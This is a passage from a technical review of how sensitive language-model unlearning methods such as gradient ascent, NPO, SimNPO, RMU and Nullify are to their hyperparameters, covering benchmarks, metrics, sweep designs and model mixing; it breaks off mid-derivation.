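# Hyperparameter sensitivity of language model unlearning methods

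## Unlearning methods and the settings each one exposes

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. For large language models, the motives are mostly legal and safety-related. A model may have memorised personal details that someone has a right to erase, passages of a copyrighted book, or facts that would help a person make a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on the problem published since 2021. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also lists biased reasoning, toxic responses and planted backdoors as things a developer might want to remove.

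Deleting the unwanted text and retraining from scratch removes its influence cleanly, but takes far too much compute for a large model. Some earlier schemes split the training data into shards so that a deletion request meant retraining only one part, but the developer has to set this up before training begins. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further on a loss designed to produce forgetting. The ideal result is still a model that behaves as if it had been retrained without the deleted text.

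Fine-tuning for unlearning usually uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. The split can be exact in an artificial test but is less precise in realistic cases. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used biosecurity text as the forget set and general encyclopaedia text as the retain set, but any such retain set covers only a small part of what the model should keep.

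Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, call the two goals removal and retention. They conflict because the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) store both the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. Either goal is easy to meet alone. An unmodified model retains everything, and a model that answers every question with "I don't know" has in a sense forgotten perfectly, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization*, though it is useless.

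The outcome of an unlearning run depends on the method and its hyperparameters, the values set before training starts. Unlearning that is too strong also removes knowledge the model should keep (over-unlearning), and in the extreme case the model's ordinary output turns to gibberish (collapse). If unlearning is too weak, the target knowledge remains (under-unlearning). Useful results lie between these extremes.

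### The vocabulary of training

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training objective. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction that increases the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of that step. An epoch is one pass through the data, which in unlearning usually means one pass through the forget set, with retain examples drawn alongside.

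Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the field's most used benchmark in *TOFU*. They trained for five epochs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 question-answer pairs. This comes to about 60 weight updates on their largest forget set, which has 400 pairs, and at most ten on their smallest, which has 40. Other experiments specify steps instead of epochs. For example, the biosecurity runs in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* lasted 125 steps with four examples per batch.

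Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training fewer parameters. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $h = W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 (the inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share) adjusts 65,536. The rank is one more setting to choose. Qiu and colleagues note that standard LoRA often does poorly at selective unlearning because it leaves the model too little freedom to change.

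### One form, several losses

Nearly all the standard methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_f$ is the forget loss, $L_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda$ is the retain weight, which sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Some papers write $\alpha$ instead of $\lambda$, and some also multiply the forget loss by a separate factor. This extra factor matters little with AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Zhang and colleagues remark that because AdamW rescales gradients, changing the loss weights does not change the effective learning rate. The ratio of the two weights is the important quantity.

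In the formulas below, $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $p_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model gave it before unlearning. The usual retain loss is the ordinary training loss, $L_r = -\log p_\theta(y|x)$, averaged over the retain set. Each forget loss is written for a single example, and the full loss is the average over the forget set.

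**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set:

$$L_f = \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

Plain gradient ascent has no retain term. Its loss is the log-probability of the true answer, which has no lower bound. The loss is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01, and −13.8 at 0.000001, so training keeps pushing the probability down long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

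GradDiff (gradient difference) keeps this forget loss and adds the usual retain loss. In the version of Maini and colleagues the two terms simply have equal weight, so $\lambda = 1$; later work treats it as a setting. Their KL variant swaps the retain loss for

$$L_r = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

computed at each token of the retain text. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they match. The ordinary retain loss pulls the model towards the correct retain answers. The KL version pulls it towards whatever the original model predicted, mistakes included. Both versions leave the forget term without a floor, and only the retain term stands between a long run and collapse.

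**Negative Preference Optimization** (NPO) supplies the floor. Its origin is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget answer as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, drop the missing half of the DPO formula, and get

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

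where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient shows more clearly what $\beta$ does. It equals the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}+p_0(y|x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W$ is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks and the push weakens, which is why ascent and NPO respond so differently to long training. $W$ shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. If the probability of each token in a fifty-token answer falls by a tenth, the whole answer becomes about 200 times less likely, and $W$ drops to 0.01 at $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.74 at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO then becomes gradient ascent.

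Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the comparison with the original model. At the first step $W$ is 1 for every example, whether the model had memorised the answer firmly or barely at all, so NPO spends effort on answers that were nearly gone to begin with. Their **SimNPO** removes $p_0$ and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead:

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x)-\delta\right)$$

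With a larger margin $\delta$, the answer's probability falls further before the unlearning gradient fades. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ a weight of $2\sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x)+\delta\big)$, apart from the factor $1/|y|$. With $\beta = 4.5$ and an answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, this weight is 0.08 without a margin and 0.21 with a margin of 1.

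Values of $\beta$ do not transfer between the two losses, because NPO applies it to the whole answer and SimNPO to the average token. For a fifty-token answer, a SimNPO $\beta$ of 4.5 corresponds to 4.5/50 = 0.09 in NPO, close to a common choice there. The name SimNPO also refers to more than one loss. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain term, while *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library for comparing methods, includes one. The formula in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* has no margin. Omitting either term is equivalent to choosing a retain weight or margin of zero.

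**Refusal training** gives the model something to say in place of the forgotten answer. IdkNLL trains it in the ordinary forward direction to reply with some version of "I don't know", written $y_{\text{idk}}$:

$$L_f = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)$$

Maini and colleagues wrote a hundred such replies and called the method "Preference Optimization", although the loss contains no preference comparison. Nothing in it pushes the true answer down directly. The answer loses probability only because the refusal gains it. IdkDPO does both jobs at once by using the full DPO formula, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer $y$ as the rejected one:

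$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{p_0(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)$$

AltPO, a related method, uses this same formula and so exposes the same settings, but it replaces the refusal with a plausible false answer that the model generates.

**Self-distillation** trains a model on an edited copy of its own predictions. The standard example is UNDIAL. Before a model produces probabilities it produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. UNDIAL takes the original model's logits $z_0$, subtracts a fixed amount $\beta$ from the logit of the token to forget, and trains the model to match the resulting distribution:

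$$z_{\text{adj}} = z_0 - \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}_{y}, \qquad L_f = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{adj}})\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_\theta)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_y$ marks the target token, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in NPO. If the original model gives the target token a probability of 0.9, subtracting 3 from the token's logit lowers that probability to 0.31, and subtracting 10 lowers it to 0.0004. The target distribution stays the same throughout training, which gives training a fixed endpoint that depends on $\beta$.

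**Representation methods** leave the output alone and work on the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer $\ell$, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation there, and $u$ is a fixed random vector:

$$L_f = \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_r = \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

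Training aims to make text from the forget set produce meaningless activations at layer $\ell$ while text from the retain set keeps its original ones. If $u$ has length one, the steering coefficient $c$ is the length of the target vector for forget-set activations. It also affects the balance between the forget and retain terms. Once $c$ is large compared with ordinary activations, the forget gradient grows roughly in proportion to it, so raising $c$ partly has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. As Qiu and colleagues describe, the method computes its loss at layer $\ell$ and updates only that layer and the two before it, so the choice of layer also determines which weights can change.

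The table shows which settings each method has. Numbers are the values Dorna and colleagues searched for that method on a Llama model with one billion weights and 16 layers. "Yes" means the method has the setting, but their search lists no separate values for it.

| Method | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Epochs | λ | β | Margin δ | Steering coefficient c | Layer ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
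| GradDiff | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | 1, 2, 5, 10 | – | – | – | – |
| KL variant | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| NPO | 1, 2, 5 | yes | 1, 2, 5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | – | – | – |
| SimNPO | 1, 2, 5 | yes | yes | 3.5, 4.5 | 0, 1 | – | – |
| IdkNLL | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | 1, 2, 5, 10 | – | – | – | – |
| IdkDPO | 1, 2, 5 | yes | 1, 2, 5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | – | – | – |
| UNDIAL | 1, 10, 30 | yes | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 10, 30 (subtracted from a logit) | – | – | – |
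| RMU | 1, 2, 5 | yes | yes | – | – | 1, 10, 100 | 6, 11, 16 |

Gradient ascent has two settings, and SimNPO and RMU have five each. A dash under "Layer" means only that the loss does not require a choice of layer. NPO and GradDiff can still be restricted to certain layers or run through LoRA, which adds settings that the formula does not show. Several newer losses are designed to make the choice of settings matter less.

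### Benchmarks

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language model unlearning.

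MUSE tests the removal of news articles and books from a model fine-tuned on them. It scores word-for-word reproduction, answers to questions about the content, and privacy, which it measures with attacks that predict whether a given text was in the training data.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and text collections for unlearning. Researchers apply the benchmark to off-the-shelf models that already have this knowledge, so they usually have no model retrained without it for comparison. Instead, they check that the model keeps its general abilities after unlearning.

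RWKU also works on off-the-shelf models, and its targets are famous real-world entities. It tests memorisation of the target, as well as reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency to see what else unlearning has changed.

### Scores

Forget Quality, TOFU's measure of removal, is calculated from the Truth Ratio. This is the average probability of five wrong answers, written in the same format as the correct one, divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. For a question about the genre in which an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes, the correct answer is historical fiction and one wrong answer is romance. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model still favours the correct answer.

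Maini and colleagues compute this ratio on every forget question for the unlearned model and for a model never trained on the forget set. They then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the Forget Quality, which is high when the test detects no clear difference between the models. In their examples, the p-value was 0.90 for two models trained and tested on the same retain data, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a retain-only model and a model trained on all the data, both tested on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

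A model that overshoots, assigning the truth a far lower probability than a model with no knowledge would, also fails the test. The result depends on the number of questions too. By the standard approximation for this test, a p-value above 0.05 requires a gap below about 0.10 with 400 questions but only below about 0.30 with 40, so the same gap can pass on the smallest forget set and fail on the largest.

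Model Utility, TOFU's measure of retention, is the harmonic mean of nine scores. The model answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and the world in general. Each group is scored on the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's wording and the reference answer (ROUGE), and a rescaled Truth Ratio. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 and a harmonic mean of 0.30.

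Extraction Strength needs no retrained model. It measures how little of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that suffices. Take the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and count each of its ten words as a token. A model that finishes the sentence from the first two words scores 0.8. One that needs nine of them scores 0.1. Researchers want a low value on the forget set and a high one on the retain set.

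Wang and colleagues compared five candidate scores on models before and after attacks meant to restore the knowledge, and chose this one because its values before and after the attacks were the most consistently related. Dorna and colleagues ranked it first of twelve in a different test, which combined resistance to interventions with the ability to distinguish models trained on the facts from models that were not. However, the score can understate how much a model retains. A model that loses the phrasing but still supplies "Historical Fiction" after the first eight words scores only 0.2, although it has kept the one fact in the sentence.

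With any of these scores, one method can do better on removal while another does better on retention, so the scores alone don't determine which method is better. Wang and colleagues address this with model mixing. They average the weights of the original and unlearned models, choosing the proportion that restores retention to a set level, and then compare the methods' removal at that level.

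## What it means for a method to be sensitive

A method is sensitive if modest changes to its settings turn a good result into a bad one. To measure this, one first has to decide what counts as good. The working range does so with two thresholds, one for forgetting and one for retained utility, and contains every setting at which the method meets both:

$$W(a,b)=\{\,s : F(s)\ge a \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge b\,\}$$

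Here $s$ is a complete choice of settings, $F(s)$ is the forgetting score of the resulting model, and $U(s)$ is its utility score. The first inequality is reversed for scores where low means forgotten, such as Extraction Strength on the forget set. A method is more sensitive when its working range is narrower.

Researchers usually vary learning rates and loss weights by multiples, so a ratio is the natural measure of how wide the working range is. A method that works from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ has a range of a factor of four. When several hyperparameters vary together, one can count the share of tested combinations that pass, but that share also depends on which combinations the researchers tried. Adding learning rates that always fail lowers the share without changing the method. If the last value in a sweep still passes, the sweep gives only a lower bound on the width of the range.

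The position of a method's working range matters as well as its width. Using the same configuration for every method assumes that they share an operating range, which *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found "far from true" when testing unlearning in models that handle both images and text. Two methods might each work over a tenfold range of learning rates but have no working value in common. At any shared learning rate, at least one of them would then appear to fail.

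### Best scores, seeds and metrics

A method's best score depends on a single setting, while its working range depends on all the others too. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes a case where tuning does not help. A model had to forget the occupations of invented people and remember their university majors. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, while PINT, the paper's own method, kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU's layer and other settings did not close the gap. With any reasonable utility threshold, RMU's working range on this task is empty over the settings tried, which reflects a limit on what the method can do rather than sensitivity.

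Shkabrii and colleagues compare methods by their whole forgetting-utility frontier because the rule for picking one model per method can change the ranking, a problem they credit Dorna and colleagues with identifying. They run a method at many settings, plot every resulting model by forgetting and utility, and keep the models that no other setting beats on both. The area under this frontier is 1 if the method reaches the target level of forgetting without losing utility. Over about 2,400 settings, seven methods and eight benchmarks, PINT had an average area of 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

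A frontier still reflects only the best scores, though. Their search covers about 43 settings per method and benchmark. Two methods could have the same frontier even if 35 of the first method's 43 settings lay close to it and only five of the second's did. Someone who has time for only three runs should prefer the first method, but the area would be the same for both.

Random variation is a different matter again. Two runs with identical settings can differ because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed determines. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the seed used to train the original model from the seed of the unlearning run. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

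$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Extra unlearning runs on the same original model shrink only the second term, the variance between unlearning runs. For UNSIR, a method for image classifiers, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. The standard error would therefore be 6.4 percentage points with ten unlearning runs on one original model, and 2.5 with one run on each of ten original models.

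Their language model experiment was small, using five fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-weight Llama model and TOFU's smallest forget set, but the scores for gradient ascent covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. The noise can be much smaller. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeated a SimNPO comparison on TOFU with three seeds and found a gain of 0.100, about thirty times the seed-to-seed standard deviation. Run length may explain part of such differences. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the confidence intervals over four seeds were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened. With one run per setting, a sweep cannot distinguish a setting within the working range that consistently fails from one that failed because of an unlucky seed.

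Whether a method has a working range can depend on the metric, even when the models are the same. On the news articles in MUSE, Shkabrii and colleagues found that every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retrained model. When they scored word-for-word reproduction instead, PINT matched the retrained model with 91% of utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%. If the utility threshold were 80%, none of these methods would have a working setting on the first metric, but PINT and gradient ascent would each have at least one on the second.

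### Three ways to run a sweep

The design that needs the fewest runs changes one setting at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a typical recent example, tried one coefficient at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on TOFU's 1% forget set with everything else fixed, and chose 0.01. It tested its regularisation strength separately, on the 5% forget set, so the two sweeps cannot show whether the best value of one depends on the other. For NPO, Wang and colleagues used the result of the first sweep in the second, choosing β at λ = 1 and then λ at that β.

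In an invented example that shows the weakness of this design, two settings can each be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and the method works only when their product is 16. In a sweep that starts from (4, 4) and changes one setting at a time, 4 is the only value of either setting that works, so the method looks extremely fragile even though five pairs work, from (1, 16) to (16, 1). This design can also make a method look too robust. If the method works whenever the product is at most 64, raising either setting alone to 16 is harmless, but raising both gives a product of 256 and the method fails, and the sweep doesn't include that pair. Trade-offs like these are common in unlearning, for example between RMU's steering coefficient and its retain weight.

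A grid tries every combination, so it can find these patterns, but the number of runs grows quickly. Three settings with five values each take 125 runs, against 13 for one-at-a-time sweeps from a common starting point. Researchers therefore use coarse grids, which can miss a narrow diagonal band of good combinations. The values Dorna and colleagues searched for NPO, for example, form 27 combinations, with only three values of each setting. Even when a grid finds an interaction, readers can't see it if the paper reports only the winning combination or only the best score for each value of one setting.

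Random search draws each combination of settings at random from a chosen region. Twenty-seven draws give 27 different values of every continuous setting, which helps when only one or two of the settings matter. The share of draws that pass is also a fair estimate of how much of the region works. But if 5% of the region works, 27 independent draws miss that part entirely about a quarter of the time. If the good combinations of two settings lie along a diagonal, a plot of score against either setting alone looks like noise, because each value of one setting works with some values of the other and fails with the rest.

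Adaptive searches, which use earlier scores to choose each new trial, are better at finding a good setting but worse at showing how performance varies across the range, because they stop sampling regions that score poorly. For its final runs, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) fixed one configuration for each combination of benchmark, model and method. This is a sensible way to compare tuned methods, but the selected values don't show how nearby settings would perform.

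### A worked example: Nullify on TOFU

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, published unusually full sweeps for a method that involves no training. Nullify leaves the weights alone and adds a correction to the activations in ten of the model's layers as it reads a prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, M h_\star, \qquad M = \Delta P$$

Here $h_\star$ is the activation at the prompt's last token and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, a negative number. The matrix $P$ removes most of the directions that retained questions use. The matrix $\Delta$ then maps what is left of a forget question's activation onto a target vector $r$, the average difference between the model's activations after the memorised answer and after "I don't know". Since $\alpha$ is negative, the correction moves the model towards not knowing. To find $\Delta$, the method solves

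$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta P H_f - R\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

where $H_f$ holds the activations for all the forget questions and $R$ holds a copy of $r$ for each one.

Here λ is a ridge penalty, not the retain weight. Nullify has no retain loss and protects retained knowledge mainly through $P$. The penalty keeps the correction $\Delta$ from growing large to achieve a perfect fit. Along a direction where the forget activations have total squared size $s$, the penalised solution delivers only a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the unpenalised push. Too small a λ is also a problem, because $P$ removes the retained activations only approximately and a large $\Delta$ can amplify the remainder.

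The sweep below uses TOFU's 5% forget set and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. For each λ, Zhai and colleagues report the α that gave the highest Forget Quality. The last column, calculated here from the p-values, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, expressed as a number of questions out of 200.

| λ | Model Utility | Chosen α | Forget Quality | Gap (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
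| 0.3 | 0.556 | −1.5 | 0.000 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | −1.5 | 0.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.606 | −1.5 | 0.068 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.621 | −1.5 | 0.866 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.623 | −1.5 | 0.628 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.622 | −2.0 | 0.965 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.623 | −2.5 | 0.545 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.627 | −2.0 | 0.466 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.625 | −3.0 | 0.628 | 15 |
| 300 | 0.628 | −3.0 | 0.142 | 23 |

The same ten rows could support a claim that Nullify hardly needs tuning or a claim that it needs a lot, depending on the Forget Quality threshold. With the usual Forget Quality threshold of 0.05 and a Model Utility threshold of 0.60, every tested λ from 1 to 300 passes. This range spans a factor of 300, and perhaps more, since 300 was the largest value tested. With a Forget Quality threshold of 0.5, every tested λ from 3 to 100 passes except 50. At 0.8, only λ = 3 and λ = 10 pass, and λ = 5 fails between them. Model Utility stays between 0.61 and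 0.63 from λ = 1 upwards, so the Forget Quality threshold determines which of these values pass.

The dip at λ = 5 probably means little. With 200 questions, the gap between the distributions can change only in steps of 1/200, and each step changes the p-value by a larger amount. Between λ = 3 and λ = 5, the gap grows from 12 questions to 15, and Forget Quality drops from 0.866 to 0.628. The same paper lists SimNPO at 0.99 on this forget set and Nullify at 0.96, which is a difference of one question in the gap.

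High p-values are also a poor basis for fine distinctions. If two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject roughly four in five perfect matches. TOFU's samples are not independent, because both models answer the same questions, and this tends to raise the p-values. Even so, a threshold of 0.8 lacks the clear meaning of 0.05, above which the test detects no difference.

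Zhai and colleagues say that each sweep varies one setting and fixes the other two, but in their λ table they chose α separately for each row. The chosen value moves from −1.5 at small λ to −3.0 at large λ, as the shrinkage formula would predict. For example, in a direction with $s = 100$, raising λ from 10 to 100 cuts the delivered fraction of the push from 0.91 to 0.5, and changing α from −2.0 to −3.6 restores the original push. In a weaker direction with $s = 10$, the same two changes leave only a third of the original push, so a stronger α only partly compensates for a larger λ.

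The table therefore shows whether some α can make a given λ work. It does not show the effect of changing λ while α stays at −2.0, and the range of λ values that work in that case can only be the same or narrower. Picking the best of several noisy scores also raises every row a little.

Zhai and colleagues' separate sweep of α, at λ = 10, gives some idea of how much a wrong α lowers Forget Quality, which is 0.545 at −1.6, 0.965 at −2.0 and 0.713 at −2.5. They describe a plateau above 0.92 from −2.3 to −1.9, but their table has 0.903 at −2.1. That value may be a misprint, since no whole number of questions produces it.

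Re-optimising α is defensible because changing it does not require solving for $\Delta$ again, and evaluating a new value takes about two minutes. But Zhai and colleagues choose α by Forget Quality, which requires a model retrained without the forget set. A developer with a real deletion request has no such model and would have to choose α by some other score.

Zhai and colleagues also attribute the flat utility to the construction of $P$ rather than to tuning. Most of their results support this. Utility stays between 0.61 and 0.63 when they vary the share of directions that $P$ keeps from 0.40 to 0.90, and without $P$ it is only 0.36 even at a mild α of −0.3. In the first two rows of the λ table, however, utility falls to 0.556 with $P$ in place.

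### Calibration by model mixing

Wang and colleagues take re-optimisation further and build it into the evaluation. In a framework called "Unlearning with Control", they use model mixing to equalise retention before comparing removal. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the unlearned ones, the mixed weights are

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,\theta_0 + m\,\theta, \qquad 0\le m\le 1$$

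They look for the largest $m$ at which the mixed model keeps a share $\tau$ of the original Extraction Strength on retained data, with $\tau$ at 0.95 for the small model Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. (Weight averaging has other uses too: *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses it to replace repeated tuning.)

A binary search finds $m$, starting at 0.5, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. If the mixed model retains enough, the search tests 0.75 next, and otherwise it tests 0.25. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests locate $m$ to within about 0.001. The search works only if retention falls steadily as $m$ rises, which Wang and colleagues found to be approximately true. The alignment is inexact in practice. In their results for 5% forgetting on Llama-2-7B, the calibrated models kept between 86% and 94% of the original retention score, against a target of 90%.

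Wang and colleagues argue that mixing is a better way to equalise retention than retuning each method, because it is smooth. Their curves of Extraction Strength against $m$ change gradually, whereas small changes in hyperparameters can move the scores sharply, and even intensive tuning often failed to bring retention back to the desired level. Retuning also requires a different procedure for every method and a new unlearning run for every attempt, while mixing needs only the two sets of weights.

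This argument works well for comparing what different methods can achieve, but it creates a problem for measuring sensitivity because mixing can repair a model that a bad setting has ruined. One example is 1% forgetting on Llama-2-7B, where the model scored 0.83 on retained data and 0.80 on the forget set before unlearning.

| Method | Retained, before mixing | Forget set, before mixing | Retained, after mixing | Forget set, after mixing |
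|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.754 | 0.133 |
| NPO | 0.498 | 0.120 | 0.738 | 0.254 |
| RMU | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.756 | 0.509 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent had collapsed completely, while NPO had kept 60% of its retention score. After mixing, gradient ascent ranks higher because it has similar retention and about half as much of the forget set left. This comparison is fair if the developer deploys the mixed model, but not if they deploy the unlearned model as it stands, because the ranking is then based on a model that nobody will use.

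Calibrating to a higher retention target $\tau$ exposes more of the damage. The ranking of methods on removal changes with $\tau$ in Wang and colleagues' table for 5% forgetting on Llama-2-7B, although they state that it does not depend on $\tau$. Gradient ascent ranks third of six when $\tau$ is 0.4 or 0.6 and last when it is 0.9, while NPO rises from fourth to second. The retention target acts as a utility threshold, as it does in the definition of the working range.

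A sweep scored only after mixing can make a method look more tolerant than it is, since a setting that wrecks the model may still pass once enough of the original weights are mixed back in. Publishing the scores before mixing and the chosen $m$ for each setting would reveal this. If the developer will also use mixing in practice, $m$ is one more setting to choose, and choosing it requires its own retention data.

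## Learning rate and training length

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far unlearning can move the weights. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, or $\eta T$ over $T$ steps. If the gradient's sign flips at random, most steps cancel and the weight ends up about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from where it began. TOFU's original settings on its largest forget set (a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and about 60 steps) give distances of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ respectively. In most runs the weights move less than this, because the learning rate rises gradually at the start (warm-up) and falls towards zero later.

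Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps doubles $\eta T$, but extra steps only matter if the loss's gradient is still changing the weights. Unlearning losses differ a great deal in how long this continues.

### The gradient on a single token

Take one token $y$ with logit $z_y$ and probability $p$. For gradient ascent, where the loss is $\log p$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial z_y} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial L_f}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \ \text{ for every other token } j$$

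Gradient ascent lowers a target token's logit $z_y$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so the gradient is largest for tokens the model is already unlikely to produce. Ordinary training has the same gradient with the opposite sign, which shrinks as training raises $p$ toward 1, but it does not shrink as ascent lowers $p$ toward 0. The same weights also produce the logits for unrelated text, so continuing to lower a forgotten token's logit can damage the model's predictions on that text.

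NPO multiplies this gradient by its weight $W$, which shrinks as the whole answer becomes less likely. The table shows how much of the gradient remains.

| Fall in the answer's probability | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Hundredfold | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability down by 50 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

With β = 0.1, NPO is still close to plain gradient ascent after a short answer's probability falls a hundredfold. For a long answer, its gradient weight $W$ can shrink too early. If the probability of every token in a hundred-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the answer's log-probability drops by about 50 and $W$ falls to about one hundredth of its original value. Each correct token is still the most likely choice, so a model that always picks the most likely token would recite the whole answer. Real answers rarely fade so evenly, but the example shows why a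 low $W$ does not guarantee that the model has forgotten.

A simplified calculation shows how the two losses respond to longer training. Suppose a full-strength push lowers the answer's log-probability by $k$ per step, and let $d$ be the total fall. Ascent gives $d = kT$. For NPO, the push weakens as $d$ grows, and the solution is

$$d + \frac{e^{\beta d}-1}{\beta} = 2kT$$

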